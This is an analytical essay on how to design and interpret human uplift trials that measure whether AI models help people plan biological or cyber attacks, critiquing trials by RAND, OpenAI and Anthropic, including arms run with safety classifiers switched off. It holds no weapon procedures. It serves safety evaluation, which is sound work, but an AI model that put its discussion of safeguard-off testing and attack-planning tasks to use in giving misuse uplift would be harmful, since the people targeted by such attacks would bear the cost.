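Skill with AI is the exception to the matching rule because it affects only the AI arm. Control participants have no model to use. Researchers should choose how much training the AI arm gets, and what software surrounds the model, to suit the actor. If an expert writes a novice's prompts, for example, that participant no longer represents a novice actor.

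### Three actors

For a lone novice with a laptop, a few hundred dollars and public sources, the relevant comparison is between an internet-only arm and an AI arm with the same internet access. With a closed-book control, the measured uplift would include everything the novice could have found by searching. The uplift would come out too low if the control were a literature arm and the AI arm had no journals. This second error may be small, because many novices can't follow a specialist paper. If the journals don't help them, the literature and internet-only controls will score about the same.

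An internet-only control arm can give participants fewer resources than a real novice would have. If participants may only read the web, they can't post a question on a forum or write to a scientist under some pretext, as a real novice could. The trial then overstates uplift to the extent that strangers would have given the same answers as the model.

Zhang's graduate researcher has advanced training in microbiology and works alone, with a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and one to six months. Zhang recommends testing PhD students or postdocs for this profile, where second-year undergraduates would be a poor substitute, and setting them planning tasks, because the researcher already knows most of the facts. The control should be a literature arm with the same laboratory resources. Here are some invented average scores out of 100 for such participants:

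| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 40 | 58 |
| Internet and journals | 50 | 60 |

The researcher's true uplift is 60 − 50 = 10 points. It would appear to be 20 if the control arm had only the internet and the AI arm was fully equipped. Withholding journals from both arms would give 18, which is the correct figure for an equally trained person without journal access. Giving journals only to the control arm would give 8. A developer who had decided to act on an uplift of 15 points or more would act only on the results of 20 and 18.

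A university researcher can also ask colleagues why an experiment failed without arousing suspicion, and for someone at this level a colleague may be the closest substitute for a chatbot. A literature arm whose participants work alone omits this help and probably overstates the uplift. Trials that use a harmless task could give participants in every arm a few hours with an experienced adviser.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded expert team. The control arm for this actor should be a team of recent PhDs with journals, software, paid consultants and, under Anthropic's baseline, an AI model from 2023. The AI arm should have the same resources plus the new model. An internet-only control would badly overstate the uplift, since such a team can buy nearly any source.

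The easiest way to understate it is less obvious. Anthropic's worry is that the model could replace a scarce specialist. If the researchers put such a specialist on the control team, they have already supplied what the model was supposed to provide, and the uplift will look close to zero or negative. A team with a specialist is useful as a third arm, though. Suppose ordinary teams average 40, teams with the model 55 and teams with a specialist 60. The model's share of the specialist's contribution is:

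(55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 75%

This measures almost directly what the threshold describes, but it would be very hard to carry out. If only a few hundred people in the world qualify, ten teams would need ten of them. It might be more realistic to have a handful of specialists do the task once and use their work as a benchmark, though this would be much less precise.

### Novices or experts?

Most of the misuse trials described so far tested novices, and there is a real dispute about whether they should have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* defends a narrow band of people who have some technical education but not much. Its case for leaving out the completely unskilled is that they can't turn a model's guidance into action, and that they face so many barriers between an idea and a working weapon that even a very capable model adds little risk. (For the nuclear scenario, which is mostly about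 smuggling, it sets no minimum.)

That may well be true today, and nearly all of Beam's users scored zero, which is weak evidence for it. But an uplift trial is meant to test whether a model can help an untrained person overcome those barriers, and Amazon's researchers assume the answer. The assumption also gets weaker as models get better at explaining things. Adding a small group of untrained participants, reported separately, would be an inexpensive way to check it.

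One of the study's two reasons for excluding experts is that they can already plan or carry out attacks, so including them would inflate the measured effect. I think this gets the direction wrong. In a randomized trial, experts land in both arms, and their existing knowledge raises both averages. Suppose half the participants are novices who go from 10 to 30 with AI, and half are experts who go from 80 to 85. The mixed trial shows an uplift of 12.5 points, well below the novices' 20. Experts would inflate the result only if chance put more of them in the AI arm or if they gained more from the model than novices did. The mixed average is still a problem because it matches neither group's uplift, but reporting the groups separately would fix that without excluding experts.

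The assumption that experts need no help is also doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money and members with graduate training in biology, but its biological weapons programme failed. Zhang draws on research into past weapons programmes that distinguishes experts from "sub-experts", who have advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of weapons work. Sub-experts have specific gaps that a model might fill.

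The other reason is that some safety thresholds, including those in Amazon's own framework and OpenAI's High threshold, depend on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. This isn't true of OpenAI's Critical threshold, part of which covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or of Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. A developer can't use a trial with undergraduates to decide whether its model has reached either of these two thresholds.

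Critics of novice trials argue that expert uplift matters more. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a new capability well before novices do. If developers wait for novices to succeed, the argument goes, experts will already have had dangerous help for years.

I think whether experts benefit first depends on the task. Experts have little to gain on tasks they can already do, so novices will show uplift earlier there. The cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues weakly supports this, since novices gained more on the easiest exercise. But if nobody can yet do the task reliably, as with developing a new kind of weapon, a novice won't know where to begin and the expert should gain first. The critics' warning is therefore most persuasive for novel threats, which could also do the most damage.

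Whether uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices depends partly on how many of each there are. Suppose one person in a million would commit a mass killing if they had the means. That would be about 300 people among 300 million Americans, and 0.2 among roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. Raising novices' chance of success by 0.1 percentage points would then add 0.3 expected attacks, while raising experts' chance by 20 points would add 0.04. The novice uplift would therefore add more expected harm unless an expert's attack did over 7.5 times as much harm as a novice's.

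It easily might, because an expert could attempt something far worse. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do this, and that every member of the public would persist long enough to try. The FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. One case can't refute an estimate this rough, but it is a reason not to treat 0.2 as zero.

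METR takes a middle position. In its post on the 2025 laboratory trial, it argues that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts are both feasible and essential. Those trials will also be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure, and dangerous research needs closer oversight. Recruiting is difficult partly because experts range from new postdocs to professors with 20 years in the field, and a few of either can skew the results of a small arm. Oversight may be the hardest problem to solve. Researchers can reduce it by using harmless tasks, but they learn less about the real threat as the tasks become less like it.

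The METR researcher also thinks the novice trial is informative about many other threat models, because AI models' benchmark scores tend to rise together across subjects. I find this less convincing. Correlated scores are evidence that a model good at one subject is good at others, but they don't show that a novice and an expert would gain similar amounts from using it.

### When nobody knows what the actor has

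Researchers need to know an actor's resources to choose a matching control arm, and they often don't. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google acknowledges that its harm estimates for different actors and scenarios are highly uncertain because historical data is lacking, though it still finds them useful for deciding which scenarios to look at first. Even access to journals can be hard to determine, since a lone novice officially has none but may have a friend with a university login.

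Any control arm implies a threat actor, so researchers can't avoid the problem by declining to describe one. They can test whether their uncertainty about the actor's resources matters by measuring uplift with and without the resource in question, much as Zhang's form allows a range of tiers where a single tier would be a guess. In the invented scores above, uplift was 18 points without journals and 10 with them. A developer who would act on anything over 5 points would act in either case, so it doesn't need to settle whether the actor has journal access. If the threshold were 15 points, the decision would depend on that access, and the developer would have reason to investigate whether the actor could use a friend's login.

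If the budget covers only one comparison, the choice of control arm depends on which mistake would be worse. Leaving out a resource the threat actor may not have will usually make the model look more dangerous, and the developer may add safeguards it doesn't need. Including it risks releasing a dangerous model with too few safeguards. For a weapon that could kill thousands, I would accept the risk of unnecessary safeguards, but I wouldn't go as far as a closed-book control, which will make almost any competent model look dangerous and so can't help anyone decide which models need more safeguards.

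### Comparing tailored trials

If every study builds its control arm around its own threat actor, the results become harder to compare across studies. Zhang replies that they are already hard to compare, since each laboratory is "measuring a delta against a different zero" without stating what that zero is. A shared form lets laboratories disagree about which actor matters, but makes the disagreement visible.

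This reply is fair but incomplete, because knowing that two trials used different controls doesn't let a reader convert one result into the other. Zhang's six attributes also allow 12,500 different profiles, and if researchers used that full range, hardly any two studies would match. Using a few standard actors, perhaps close to the three above, would make trials somewhat less realistic, but the gain in comparability would be much larger.

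Trials could also include the same type of control arm. A study of graduate researchers might include a small internet-only arm alongside its literature arm, so that readers could compare its results with those of other trials that have an internet-only arm. The trials would still differ in participants and tasks, but they would have a control in common. The extra arm would make the study more expensive.

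Zhang also proposes a public registry where developers would file the actor profile before they knew the results. This would help even if no two profiles ever matched, because a team that has seen its data can nearly always think of an actor for whom the uplift is reassuringly small.

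## How are the access levels set up and kept apart?

Once researchers have chosen a threat actor, they have to turn the actor's resources into rules that participants can follow. For an arm with "internet access", they have to decide whether participants may post questions on a forum, read the AI summary above their search results or keep studying at home, because each of these choices can change the arm's average result.

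### What the rules have to cover

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much a specification has to include.

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Search engines, databases, preprints, online textbooks; forums to read but not post on | The same |
| AI models | None; chatbots and AI search summaries blocked | All models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including new releases |
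| Safeguards | Not applicable | Safety classifiers (filters for hazardous requests) off |
| Training | Four hours on using AI, before assignment to arms | The same |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions, no study at home | The same |
| Pay | Hourly, plus a completion bonus | The same |
| Contact | No email, messaging or outside help; separate room | The same, in another room |

The sources that participants in an arm can use determine which access level it represents. The internet-only arm in this trial could already use preprints and online textbooks, which are part of what a literature arm is supposed to add. A literature arm would therefore have differed from it mainly in having access to paywalled journals.

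Researchers should also record any source they give all participants. In the biology trial with novices, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key published paper for one long virology task. Of the eight task sets, this was the only one on which the AI group didn't do better, scoring 0.534 against 0.582 for the group without AI. The researchers suspect this was because participants could read the paper for the information they needed instead of searching for it, though a missing instruction and some refusals by the models may also have affected the result.

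Developers can change a model without renaming it, so its name doesn't fully identify it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about getting "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" while preparing a cybersecurity study. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. If participants start on different dates, some will work mostly with the old version and others with the new one. Hong and colleagues' participants all started together. They got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result mostly concerns older models.

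McCaslin and colleagues note that people with access to several models can use one to check another's work, which may raise their scores but doesn't suit a study of the risk from a single model.

A trial run with safeguards on measures what ordinary users can get from the model, and a low score may reflect refusals. Turning the safeguards off lets the trial measure what the model could contribute if they failed. Developers need to know which setting produced a result, because a reassuring result with safeguards on holds only while the safeguards keep working.

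The bonuses that McCaslin and colleagues suggest for reaching milestones encourage effort, but they also give control participants a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants on the written tasks by the hour, without bonuses, and argue that this left them little incentive to use AI secretly, though it may also have left them little incentive to persist with a hard problem. For a misuse study, offering bonuses in every arm and monitoring devices seems the better compromise, because researchers can watch for cheating more easily than they can correct for lack of effort.

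### When only one arm gets useful training

Anything that one arm gets and the other doesn't becomes part of the measured effect. In the invented four-arm trial from earlier, the literature arm averaged 36 points and the AI arm 54. Suppose the AI arm had taken a half-day course in using the model and would have averaged 49 without it. The 18-point lead then has two parts:

54 − 36 = (49 − 36) + (54 − 49) = 13 + 5

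Of the 18-point lead, the model accounts for 13 points and the course for 5. If a half-day course in literature searching had raised the literature arm to 40, the AI arm would have led by 14 points with both arms trained. The 18-point figure compares trained AI users with untrained searchers, so calling it the effect of AI access exaggerates what the model adds.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that training one arm to use AI may also "leak" relevant knowledge through the course's examples, and they suggest training both arms. Hong and colleagues did this with generic exercises, so any leaked knowledge reached both arms. But only the AI arm could use the skills taught, and the trial had no matching course in web searching, so comparing the arms still measures the combined effect of access and training.

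The same reasoning applies to software. If the AI arm gets a well-designed workspace and the control arm gets a bare browser, the workspace may account for some of the gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features disabled.

### How arms blur

Even with good rules, participants may get more or less help than their arm is meant to provide. The table shows how five such problems would affect the invented trial, whose arms should average 10, 30, 36 and 54.

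| Problem | Internet's gain over closed-book | Literature's gain over internet-only | AI's gain over literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| AI text in search results adds 3 points to the internet-only arm and 2 to the literature arm | 23 | 5 | 16 |
| A fifth of the internet-only arm secretly uses a chatbot | 24 | 2 | 18 |
| A fifth of the literature arm secretly uses a chatbot | 20 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
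| Literature participants share findings, adding 2 points to the internet-only arm | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| A quarter of the AI arm never uses the model | 20 | 6 | 13.5 |

(The chatbot rows assume that secret users gain as much as they would have with open access, which is 20 points without journals and 18 with them.)

**AI text in search results** raises the scores of every arm that can search. This makes the web look more useful compared with memory and the model look less useful compared with the web. If the text is wrong often enough to mislead people, these biases reverse. McCaslin and colleagues point out that researchers may promise a control group "2023 level online resources" (Anthropic's phrase), but that the internet has changed since 2023. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, and Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries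 with firewalls. Neither method removes web pages that people wrote with a chatbot. If the threat actor would use today's search engines, however, AI summaries belong in the control arm and aren't contamination.

When participants in a control arm secretly use a chatbot, the AI arm's lead over that arm shrinks. Cheating also distorts the comparison between control arms, making the library look less useful if it happens in the internet-only arm and more useful if it happens in the literature arm. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift trials than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug.

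In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 internet-only participants admitted using AI, and said they did so in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if these four had gained as much as a typical member of the AI arm, the trial would have underestimated the model's effect by only about 5%. But others may have used AI without admitting it. Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere.

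Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest restricted laptops, monitoring and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. They also suggest removing people who broke the rules, but this could bias the comparison in either direction. If struggling participants were more likely to turn to a chatbot, removing them would leave an unusually strong control arm and make the model look less useful. If the most resourceful people cheated, removing them would have the opposite effect. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and, as a check, report a second result that excludes the rule-breakers.

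**Sharing between participants** usually passes help from a better-equipped arm to a worse-equipped one, which narrows the gap. Separate rooms, staggered schedules and recruitment from different places all reduce sharing. In laboratory work, however, separate rooms can also distort the comparison. McCaslin and colleagues note that one person's mistake with shared equipment can ruin another's samples. If each arm has its own room, such an accident harms only one arm and can widen or narrow the measured gap.

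**Participants who barely use the model** pull the AI arm's average down towards that of the control arms. This makes the model look less useful in every comparison, but doesn't affect the differences between control arms. Hong and colleagues found that use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). McCaslin and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which people rely on the model so heavily that they forget they can search the web. This probably lowers the AI arm's score too, and the trial comes closer to comparing a chatbot with a search engine than to measuring what a chatbot adds to a search engine.

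The same amount of blurring hides a larger share of the difference between two arms when that difference is small. If a fifth of the internet-only arm secretly uses a chatbot, the AI arm's lead over it falls from 24 points to 20, a loss of one-sixth, while the literature arm's lead falls from 6 points to 2, a loss of two-thirds. If 30% of the internet-only arm cheated, access to the literature would appear to add nothing, and with more cheating it would appear to do harm. A trial with several closely spaced arms therefore needs stricter separation than one that compares only AI with the internet.

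Recruiting more people reduces chance differences between arms, but if a fifth of the control arm still cheats, the estimate is just as biased.

### Conventions that practitioners want

Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people with experience of uplift studies and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews give a limited view of developers' private trials.

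The interviewees described control groups whose resources ranged from basic web search to other software or human experts. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so even a control group without Copilot has some technological help.

The paper distinguishes a control condition, which is the comparison group inside a trial, from a baseline, which is the reference point people use to compare results across trials or over time. A trial can have a good control group and still use an outdated baseline. Updating the baseline with every release, as Meta's framework does, can hide the overall growth in capability, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

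The interviewees proposed three conventions:

- Researchers should state which tool or way of working the AI replaces.
- Where possible, trials in common settings, such as academic research, should use a standard bundle of control resources.
- Researchers should choose the control and the baseline to suit the decision that the results will inform.

A standard bundle would be especially useful for literature arms, because "specialist sources" could mean ten journals or an entire university library. The bundle would need a date and regular updates, since search engines and libraries change.

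To deal with silent updates, the interviewees want developers to label model versions clearly, keep a version fixed for the length of a study and give researchers secure access to saved copies. Researchers can't arrange most of this alone, but they can at least record the version and the dates of use, and repeat a few standard questions during the trial to see whether the answers change.

Better separation can also make a trial less realistic. Paskov and colleagues note that longer studies in natural settings give participants more chances to share information or find a chatbot, while short, tightly controlled studies may not reflect how people use AI.

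### Being offered AI and using it

In the last row of the blurring table, a quarter of the AI arm ignores the model and the measured gain is 13.5 points. This is the effect of being offered AI, known as the intention-to-treat effect. Researchers calculate it by counting all participants in their assigned arms, whatever they did afterwards.

The effect of using AI is larger here. If the offer did nothing for people who ignored it, all of the gain came from the 75% who used the model:

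effect of use = effect of offer / (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm)

13.5 / (0.75 − 0) = 18 points

The result, called the complier-average causal effect, applies only to compliers, the people who use AI if offered it and don't otherwise. The calculation fails if the offer also helped people in some other way, for instance through a training course that taught them the subject.

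Researchers also have to decide what counts as use. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Under that rule, someone who used the model for half their tasks would count as a non-user even if it helped them a lot. The formula would overstate the effect because it would attribute their gains to the heavier users. Missing records also lead to overstatement. If the logs in the example showed only 60% of the AI arm using the model, the estimate would rise from 18 points to 22.5.

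*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports an experiment that had this problem. Researchers assigned reviewers for ICML, a machine-learning conference, to different policies on using AI. The reviewers did not fully comply, and the researchers could not measure compliance reliably. The results therefore show the effects of assigning the policies, not of using AI in particular ways.

Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this problem, because people choose how much to use a model. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of AI use and success at growing cells. The models may not have helped much, or people who were struggling may have asked more questions. The trial's analysis of people who followed the protocol doesn't resolve this either, because it required good attendance but counted a single web search or AI question in eight weeks as engagement.

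The effect of the offer shows a developer deciding whether to release a model what access would do for people with the participants' habits. A determined attacker might use the model far more than the participants did, so the effect of use also matters. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends making the effect of the offer the main result and the effect of use a secondary check. This makes sense because random assignment directly supports estimates of the effect of the offer, while estimates of the effect of use also depend on assumptions and good records of use.

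### Writing the claim

Besides the items already mentioned, such as the population and the counterfactual, the *Principles and Guidelines* template for stating a result has blanks for the outcome, the study period and the limits of the finding. For the invented four-arm trial, with invented confidence intervals, the main claim might read:

> Undergraduates planned a harmless laboratory procedure over two days. Being assigned Model A with safeguards off, in addition to the internet and specialist journals, raised their average plan score by an estimated 18 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 7 to 29), compared with the internet and journals alone. Applying this result to experts, practical laboratory work or other models requires further evidence.

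For the other two contrasts, the descriptions of both the access and the counterfactual need to change. Compared with the internet alone, access to the model and the journals together raised scores by 24 points (13 to 35). Compared with memory alone, access to the model, the journals and the internet raised them by 44 points (33 to 55).

The template has no blank for how well the researchers kept the arms apart. Another sentence in it could give the share of participants in each control arm who are known to have used AI, and the share in the AI arm who never opened the model.

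## What have misuse trials with more than two groups found?

Since 2024, RAND, a US research institute, and several AI developers have run misuse trials with three or more groups. The additional groups usually used a different AI model or had different expertise, and the people without AI nearly always had ordinary internet access. None of the trials described below matches the four-arm trial in the earlier examples, which is invented.

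### Two models and fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the earliest of these trials, which used models from the summer of 2023 that newer ones have since surpassed. Teams of three played a group planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, another also had a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and a different model, LLM B. The researchers aimed to give each team a strategist, a biologist and someone experienced with language models.

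Four biology experts and four security experts graded the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility, discussed their disagreements and then gave final scores. To get an overall score, Mouton and colleagues multiplied the biology score by the security score and took the square root. This method penalises plans with uneven scores. For example, scores of 8 and 2 give 4, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

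| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A averaged 0.12 points more than the internet-only teams (P = 0.87), and teams with LLM B averaged 0.56 points less (P = 0.25). The eight teams with a model averaged 0.22 points less than the four without (P = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 for this difference. That range includes a gain of almost a quarter of the internet-only average, so the trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

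The pooled figure also combines results from two models that fell short for different reasons. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its teams went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its teams had to spend time checking its answers. The trial had no arm in which LLM A answered everything, so it can't separate the effect of LLM A's refusals from the limits of its knowledge.

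RAND's trial had 15 teams, but the P value of 0.64 covers only the 12 in the table. The other three all worked on the third scenario with a language model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. One scored 2.12 with LLM A and the other 1.25 with LLM B. The third team knew language models very well but lacked experience in biology and operations. It used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15.

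Three teams with the same scenario and model therefore scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. That is plausible, but only one team of each kind had LLM B, so the differences could as easily reflect the particular people as their type of expertise. None of the three extra teams had an internet-only counterpart, so their scores can't show whether novices or skilled users gained more from the model.

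The top score is probably too high. That team started late, and four experts graded its plan instead of eight, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A score half a point lower would have put it behind the LLM A team in the second scenario. Mouton and colleagues also attribute its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers during the exercise, not to the model. A member of one LLM A team complained that the model "doesn't seem to have anything that's not in the literature". If papers were the strongest resource available, a literature arm would have been the natural addition, but RAND added a second model and more kinds of team.

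### Skill levels and access levels

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with 100 participants in four groups. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks about biological threats. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

| Participants | Internet only | Internet and GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy |
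|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience | 25 | 25, with a version that didn't refuse | 0.88 points |
| People with at least one university biology course | 25 | 25, with the standard version | 0.25 points |

OpenAI's study has four groups, as does the invented trial with closed-book, internet-only, literature and AI arms. But OpenAI randomly assigned only access to AI, because nobody can assign a person to have a PhD. The study therefore measures one step, from the internet to the internet plus AI, in two populations, while the invented trial measures three steps in one. OpenAI's design can help show who gains from a model, but however many skill levels it includes, it can't show how much of that gain a library would have supplied.

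The experts' gain was 0.63 points larger than the students' (0.88 − 0.25), but expertise may not explain all of the difference, because the experts also used an unrestricted version of the model. Refusals occurred in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. To separate the effects of expertise and safeguards, OpenAI would have needed to give students the unrestricted version or experts the standard one. It limited the unrestricted version to vetted experts at a secure site, which is a reasonable precaution.

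The two groups differed in other ways too. About half the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which sets a stricter threshold because running more tests gives more chances of a false positive. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of participants, which makes 50 possible comparisons. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold among them would leave 0.001 for each. OpenAI notes that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

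OpenAI objects that conventional statistics mainly guard against false alarms, whereas for an early warning system, missing a danger may be far worse. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't justify choosing the most striking outcome after seeing the results. Researchers who name one main outcome in advance can apply the ordinary significance threshold to it and treat the other outcomes as exploratory.

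Some later summaries describe these designs wrongly. RAND compared three levels of access using two models it didn't name, but *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* at one point calls the trial a two-arm test of GPT-4. The same paper lists OpenAI's study among assessments without control groups, although half of the study's participants were controls.

### Safeguards on and off

Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* reports a trial in which three groups of people answered hazardous biology questions. One group had only internet search, another had a Claude 3 model without safeguards, and the third had the model with its safeguards. The group without safeguards was slightly more accurate than the search group and took less time. The group with safeguards was neither more accurate nor faster than the search group.

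Including both settings in one trial also lets researchers compare the two model arms, which shows how much help the safeguards remove. OpenAI couldn't make this comparison in its study because it gave the two versions of GPT-4 to different kinds of people.

Anthropic's published account doesn't give readers enough detail to make that comparison. It omits the scores and the number of participants, so "no change" could mean a precise estimate near zero or widely scattered results from a small group. A minor gain in one arm and none in the other also doesn't show that the safeguards made the difference, because two small groups can easily differ that much by chance. To show that, Anthropic would have needed to compare the two model arms directly. Its threshold for a closer review was a gain in accuracy of more than 25% over Google alone among people below expert level, and the trial didn't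 reach it.

### Two models sharing one control arm

By mid-2025 such trials were still rare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covered seven developers in its table *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) and listed one only for Anthropic.

That trial tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both with safeguards removed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 average was 2.53 times the control average, a gain of 38 percentage points, and the Sonnet 4 average was 1.70 times the control average, a gain of 17 points.

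Testing two models in the same trial let Anthropic reach different conclusions about them. It decided that Sonnet 4 didn't need the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3, but it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the final one.

Both ratios also depend on the same eight to ten control participants. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 3.15 for Opus 4 and 2.1 for Sonnet 4. In a group of ten, one person scoring 50 points lower would change the average that much. A control group that scores unusually high or low by chance shifts every ratio in the same direction, so two high ratios from one trial are weaker evidence than two from separate trials. The difference between the models, 63% against 42%, doesn't depend on the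 control group.

Anthropic doesn't explain what "±" means in these figures, so it is hard to tell how precise they are. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals varied, or the standard error, which describes the uncertainty in the group's average. With nine people in each group, standard deviations would imply a gain for Opus 4 of about 25 to 51 points, which would be strong evidence of uplift on this task. Standard errors would imply a gain of anywhere from −1 to 77 points, which would be very weak evidence.

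A more basic problem is that the AI arm could not have reached the upper limits Anthropic set for the trial. Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable, and a ratio of at least 5, or a gain of at least 80 points, a sign of significant additional risk. Because the control group scored 25%, the AI arm would have needed to score 125% to reach a ratio of 5, or 105% to gain 80 points. Even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic didn't apply the limits mechanically, since it treated a ratio of 2.53 as worryingly close to 2.8. But a developer that defines danger as a ratio should check, once the control results are in, that the AI arm could have reached it.

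A score 2.53 times as high also doesn't mean that people were 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Every participant made at least one critical error. If one such error is enough to make a plan fail, nobody in any group produced a workable plan, so the uplift in workable plans was zero. This is somewhat reassuring about a person who writes one plan and follows it, but less so about someone with months to find and fix the remaining mistakes, because a better first draft would help them.

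### When the control arm changes between rounds

Anthropic has also tested people with PhD-level training on a harder task, writing out a complete virology procedure. The November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 compares three models, each with its own internet-only control group. The table shows Anthropic's reported scores converted to a scale of 100, with control averages calculated from the ratios.

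| Model | Time allowed | Score with the model | Ratio to control | Implied control average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | 40.3 | 1.32 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 49.8 | 1.82 | 27.4 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 66.8 | 1.97 | 33.9 | 32.9 |

The uplift ratio was only slightly higher for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4, but the gain in points was about 50% larger. The ratio rose less because the newer control group had twice as much time as the earlier one and scored higher without AI.

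Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability. Opus 4.5 came in just below, at 1.97. Against the two-day control group its ratio would have been 2.44, but this would have credited the model with the benefit of two extra days, so Anthropic was right to use the four-day group. The margin was still tiny. If one of the 11 people in that control group had scored about six points lower out of 100, the ratio would have reached 2. (Anthropic had a second criterion, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18, and the Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.8.)

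In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic counts four arms, but in one the model worked without people. The other three were a group of six with only the internet, a group of ten with Claude Opus 4.6 and a group of 12 with Mythos Preview. The participants were again PhD-level biologists, none with a background in weapons or defence, and they had 16 hours over three days to work.

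The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group and better on average than the Opus 4.6 group, but doesn't call the second difference significant. No participant wrote a complete procedure. The internet-only group, the baseline for both models, was the smallest, and each of its six members accounts for a sixth of its average.

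In the same results, the group using the older Opus 4.5 had 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 might be worse at this task, its users might have done worse because they had three days instead of four, or they might have been weaker participants by chance. Comparing error counts from different rounds can't show which explanation is right, because the rounds had no common control group to help account for the change in conditions.

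Anthropic also changed its test of whether a result was notable. For Opus 4.5, one of the two criteria compared people using the model with people who had only the internet. For Mythos Preview, the criterion was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors in the group using the model, regardless of the control group's results. If people with the model still make several critical errors each, the model hasn't enabled them to do the task reliably, and no control group is needed to show this. But if a future group meets the criterion, the result won't show how many of its members could have done so with the internet alone.

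The series may also lack random assignment. Anthropic mentions control groups when describing these trials but doesn't say how it assigned people to them. If it recruited the groups at different times, or assigned people by availability, the groups may differ in ability as well as in access. With six to 12 people in each group, a few unusually strong biologists would be hard to spot.

### When everyone has the model

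Some of Anthropic's recent exercises have several groups but none without AI. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes one on a defensive problem, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Three specialised in plant disease, including two who were world-leading in the exact subject, and the other three were general microbiologists. All six pairs had Mythos 5 and 16 hours.

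Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called the exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be approaching its threshold for novel weapons.

The result is suggestive, but it comes from only six pairs. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. The specialists might also have had little advantage even without AI, because a strong general biologist can do well on a broad planning task. Measuring that advantage would require pairs working without AI.

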